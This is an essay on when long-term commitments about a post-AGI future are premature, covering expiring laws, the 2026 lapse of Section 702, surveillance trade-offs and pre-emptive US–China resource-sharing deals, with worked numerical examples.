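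Even a good permanent rule can contain premature details. The Thirteenth Amendment allows forced labour as a punishment for crime, and southern states soon used that exception to lease convicts to private employers. Its drafters also had no reason to ask whether a company may own an AI that turns out to be conscious. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill describes one extreme in which people own digital minds as they own software today, and another in which digital minds can vote and soon outnumber human voters. He has no good answer, so he would make early rules on AI rights explicitly temporary.

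Suppose an engineered disease has killed millions, and governments meet to write a world constitution. They need to share vaccines and inspect laboratories immediately, but they can wait to decide how a world government should choose its leaders for the next thousand years. The constitution would therefore be premature, although the emergency powers might not be.

The founders of the United Nations faced a milder version of this problem. They wrote the Charter in 1945, before the Second World War was over, and gave five countries a veto. They also arranged for the General Assembly to consider holding a review conference after ten years. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time. It still hasn't held one, and any of the five countries can block a change to the Charter.

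A permanent division of space is the clearest example of a premature commitment. Nobody knows what other star systems contain or what people will want them for, and almost everyone the division would affect has yet to be born. Bostrom's argument about delay implies that we would lose very little by waiting a few decades, but only if nobody takes the stars in the meantime.

### What waiting can gain

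Waiting has option value, the benefit of choosing after learning more. Suppose there are two ways to divide space, one worth 100 and the other 20, and nobody can yet tell which is which. Choosing now is worth 60 on average. If a few decades of study would let people pick the better one 90% of the time, waiting is worth 92. If they would still be guessing afterwards, waiting gains nothing. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to wait only if people expect to learn something.

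In *The Precipice*, Ord proposes a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from existential risks, then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future is best, and only then act on the answer. Ordinary life and politics would continue, but people would avoid anything that settled the question early, such as dividing up the galaxy.

MacAskill suggests smaller delays that governments could agree on separately. For example, a new space law could permit travel beyond the Solar System only for verified scientific purposes. He also wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless renewed, perhaps after 20 years. The term could instead end once computers had done a certain amount of work. If AI made technology advance ten times faster, a 20-year law would span two centuries' worth of change. A term based on computing would probably end much sooner.

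Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal to James Madison in 1789, arguing that every law should expire after 19 years because "the earth belongs always to the living generation". Madison replied that most property rights would vanish whenever the laws behind them expired, and that violent struggles would follow.

### What waiting can cost

Leaving a question open usually leaves the current rule in place. For space, MacAskill calls the likely default "seizers keepers", meaning whichever country or company grabs resources first keeps them indefinitely. In the example of the two ways to divide space, suppose a grab during the wait would lead to a future worth only 10. Waiting is then better than choosing now only if the chance of a grab is below 39%.

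Rivals can also make each other hurry. Tan notes in *The Suicide Region* that standard investment theory predicts delay when uncertainty is extreme, yet the United States and China are speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a catastrophe. Tan attributes this to a race in which each side tries to pre-empt the other. A moratorium on space claims would face the same pressure unless each side could see that the other was complying.

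Someone would also have to enforce the wait. A body strong enough to keep everyone away from the asteroids for 50 years might also be able to keep itself in power. An expiry date offers little protection if the same people control the renewal. Germany's Enabling Act of March 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. A parliament made up only of Nazis and their guests renewed it in 1937.

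### Surveillance against new weapons

Some dangers may need lasting controls. If a few people could start a deadly pandemic from a home laboratory, as is possible under Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, governments might want to watch every laboratory, or everyone. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that AI surveillance could find bioterrorists and coup plotters, but authoritarian governments could also use it to find dissidents.

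How long to keep such a system depends on how long the danger lasts. Suppose the chance of catastrophe each year is 1% without surveillance and 0.1% with it. Suppose also that each year of surveillance carries a 0.5% chance that whoever runs it will use it to make their rule permanent. The table shows the chance of at least one of these disasters within 50 years.

| Policy | Danger lasts 50 years | Better defences end the danger after 10 years |
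|---|---|---|
| No surveillance | 39% | 10% |
| Surveillance for 10 years | 37% | 6% |
| Surveillance for 50 years | 26% | 23% |

Keeping surveillance for the full 50 years is the best policy if the danger persists and the worst if it passes. A government that doesn't know how long the danger will last should therefore adopt a temporary power and renew it only while the danger remains. These figures are invented, though. If the yearly chance of permanent rule were 1%, surveillance would do more harm than good in every case.

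#### An American law that expired

A temporary power is useful only if it stops when nobody renews it. The United States tested this in 2026 with Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The provision lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant, and they pick up Americans' messages in the process. It lapses unless Congress renews it. Every renewal has brought a bipartisan push for stronger privacy rules, according to WBAA's *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (2026).

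In April 2026 Congress extended Section 702 for ten days and then for about six weeks, while members argued over whether to require warrants to search Americans' data. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 198 votes to 218, partly because Democrats objected to Trump's choice of acting intelligence director. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance* reports that the law lapsed the next day. Congress had missed the deadline for the first time in nearly two decades, according to Shutt in *A US spying law expires amid distrust of Trump moves*.

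The surveillance continued after the law lapsed. A court approves it for a year at a time, and the law lets each approval run its full term even if the law itself lapses first, so agencies can keep collecting until 17 March 2027. Companies that refuse to cooperate risk fines of $250,000 a day. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the director of national intelligence testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

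Congress also lacked important evidence. The court had reportedly objected to search filters that let analysts access Americans' messages without the approvals and records the law has required since 2024. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary of it, but in late October two senators complained that it had published neither.

The expiry date gave critics of the programme bargaining power but no quick way to end the surveillance. A shorter grace period would let a vote against renewal end it sooner. This might do little harm, since agencies can still seek court orders against specific targets, as Homeland Security News Wire's *FISA Section 702 Lapsed on Friday* (2026) argues. Officials reply that even a brief gap in collection could lead to deaths.

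Renewal may also happen without a separate vote on warrants. Senator Mark Warner wants to attach it to a larger bill, which reform groups fear will be the annual defence bill. More than two dozen groups opposed the idea in a letter quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*. They say reform is especially urgent because AI makes it cheaper for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data.

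AI might also make monitoring less intrusive. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention technology that could check whether people are keeping an agreement while protecting their privacy. For example, a DNA supplier could screen an order against a list of dangerous sequences without showing the order to anyone else. Such monitoring would be safer to make permanent than a system that reads everyone's messages, because a ruler could do less with it.

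### Deals that exist only before anyone has won

Fin Moorhouse argues in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) that some agreements about the future are like insurance, which has to be arranged before anyone knows whose house will burn down. They benefit everyone only while nobody knows who will win the race for advanced AI, so waiting until people are wiser would rule them out.

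#### Who would want one

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a state should prefer a guaranteed 20% of all resources to a 20% chance of getting everything. Whether it should depends on how it values resources. If value is the square root of the share, the guarantee is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2 × √1, or 0.20. The state would then prefer any guaranteed share above 4% to the gamble. If value is proportional to resources, both options are worth 0.20 and the state has no reason to make a deal. A ruler who mainly wanted no rivals might prefer the gamble.

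What people want for themselves is usually closer to the square-root case. A government that wants its citizens to be rich and its borders safe could get nearly all of that with a small fraction of the Solar System. Value is more likely to be proportional to resources for people whose moral aims have no upper limit, such as creating as many happy lives as possible.

These two kinds of people can also trade with each other. In Moorhouse's example, there is an equal chance that Annie and Bob will each own 100 units of resources or each own 10. Annie values every extra unit equally, while Bob is cautious. Bob agrees to give Annie 30 units if they each own 100, and she agrees to give him 8 if they each own 10. Annie's average rises from 55 to 66. Bob's average falls, but he now values his position as much as a guaranteed 35.5 units, up from 31.6.

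People could make similar deals about ethics. Someone who would devote everything to doing good if moral questions have objective answers could buy extra resources for that case from someone who cares less about it. A future AI that both trusted might judge whether such answers exist. If both put the chance that they exist at 10%, the buyer could multiply her resources in that case at most about tenfold. Such a deal leaves the moral question open and gives more influence to people who would act on the answer.

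#### Why the chance disappears

Moorhouse is most interested in a deal between the United States and China. In his model, the winner of the race controls 10,000 units and the loser has 1. Each side values resources by their logarithm, so every tenfold increase is worth the same. If each side is equally likely to win, a guaranteed 100 units is worth as much to it as racing. Giving each side the 100 units it needs to accept a deal therefore leaves another 9,800 to divide between them.

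That surplus shrinks as the outcome becomes clearer. It is 98% of all resources at even odds, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 9% when it has a 99% chance. If the odds are even today and will shift to 90% for one side after next year's news, waiting a year reduces the surplus by 3,784 units, whichever side is favoured. Moorhouse shows that in this model the expected surplus never rises with time, whatever the starting odds. The leader may still want to hold out for better terms, but the other side can offer it a larger share to settle now.

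The result depends on the loser ending up with almost nothing. If the loser's nuclear weapons let it keep 1,000 units instead of 1, the surplus at even odds falls from 98% to about 37%. The two sides must also roughly agree on the odds. In the original example, if each thinks it has more than about a 92% chance of winning, no division will satisfy both.

#### Whether the winner would keep its word

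A side that could take everything would have a strong reason to break the deal. Moorhouse suggests that the two sides could grow in step, so that each could punish small violations before any became decisive. This would require each side to see what the other was building, and a secret breakthrough could ruin the arrangement. The two sides could also rely on an AI-enforced treaty, or create a joint military force controlled by AI. Moorhouse is fairly unsure whether a deal on this scale is possible, but more hopeful than not.

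An unreliable deal can still be worth making, as long as it doesn't weaken the states that sign it. Suppose a state with square-root values would slow its AI programme after signing, cutting its chance of winning from 20% to 10%. It should sign only if it thinks the deal has at least a 29% chance of holding.

An enforcer strong enough to control the winner would also make the deal hard to correct. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that such agreements could last indefinitely, even if both parties came to regret them. A reader commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* suggests that the two countries go further and build a joint superintelligence aligned with "the good". That would commit them to much more than an agreement about who owns what, before anyone had agreed on what "the good" means.

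A power-sharing deal between two countries would leave most of the world without a say, and the two countries would know little about what they were dividing. But waiting would be too risky, so the deal would not be premature as long as it settled only what it had to. Moorhouse suggests that early deals could cover who owns resources and leave open how the owners use them. For private deals, he suggests limiting how much people can commit, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim. Arbiters could later cancel deals that were clearly unwise when people made them.

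He cites Russia in the 1990s as a warning. The government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it is good for | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Forcing a fresh decision | The people who hold the power control its renewal |
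| Amendment rule | Correcting mistakes | One party can block every change |
| Supermajority | Preventing hasty decisions | It blocks good changes too |
| Narrow permanent prohibition | Preventing a known wrong | Its exceptions and definitions go out of date |
| Reserved share | Leaving something for people who have had no say | Someone has to guard the reserve |

Expiry dates work best when it is safe for the rule to end. Countries created the satellite network Intelsat under interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and brought them into force four years later. MacAskill says that making the first agreements temporary helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But when New START expired, its limits on American and Russian nuclear weapons disappeared. Surveillance powers should therefore end unless legislators renew them, but limits on weapons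 should stay in force until governments agree on a replacement.

Expiry dates also work poorly for deals made before anyone knows who will win. If the deal expires after the race is over, the winner can dictate the new terms. Moorhouse adds that both sides might rush to strengthen their positions before the renewal, which could make the original deal collapse.

A supermajority requirement makes both good and bad changes harder to pass. Suppose ten groups of countries vote on a good proposal, and each has an independent 60% chance of supporting it. At least six will support it 63% of the time, but at least eight will do so only 17% of the time. If each has a 30% chance of supporting a bad proposal, requiring eight votes instead of six cuts its chance of passing from about 5% to 0.2%. A high threshold makes most sense for decisions that nobody can reverse, such as launching a settlement probe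 or making a temporary institution permanent, but ending a surveillance programme should take fewer votes.

Germany's constitution combines several of these designs. West Germany adopted it in 1949 as a provisional arrangement until reunification, but the reunited country kept it in 1990. Parliament can change most of it by two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but no amendment may affect the principle of human dignity or abolish democracy. A world constitution written in a crisis could likewise make a few protections permanent and everything else much easier to change.

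Governments could allocate a tenth of the asteroids now and reserve the rest. They would learn from the first allocation, and a mistake would affect only that tenth, as long as the first owners did not become powerful enough to take the rest. The reserve would therefore need a guardian that the first owners could not overrule.

### Testing them against the record

Political scientists could collect laws and treaties with expiry dates and record whether governments let each one end, changed it, renewed it unchanged or made it permanent. They should also check whether the activity it authorized stopped. Section 702 expired in law but continued in practice, so a study based only on statutes would misclassify it. To learn how much independent renewal matters, they could compare cases in which the people who held the power also controlled its renewal with cases in which different people did.

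Researchers could study amendment rules and supermajorities by comparing American states, which have much in common but differ in how easily they can amend their constitutions. They could measure how long each threshold delayed changes that later became widely accepted, and how often it stopped changes that other states adopted and soon reversed. For permanent prohibitions, legal historians could trace how often governments exploited an exception or a gap in a definition, as southern states did with convict labour. For reserved shares, economists could find out how often governments have raided funds set aside for future generations, and whether independent trustees prevented it.

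Economists could test early deals with experiments where two players compete for a large prize. Some pairs could negotiate before the contest and others after partial results, and the winner could choose whether to pay the loser. To find out how governments value resources, researchers could ask officials what guaranteed share they would accept instead of a 20% chance of everything. If many turned down a guaranteed 30%, the case for an early deal would be much weaker than the square-root example suggests.
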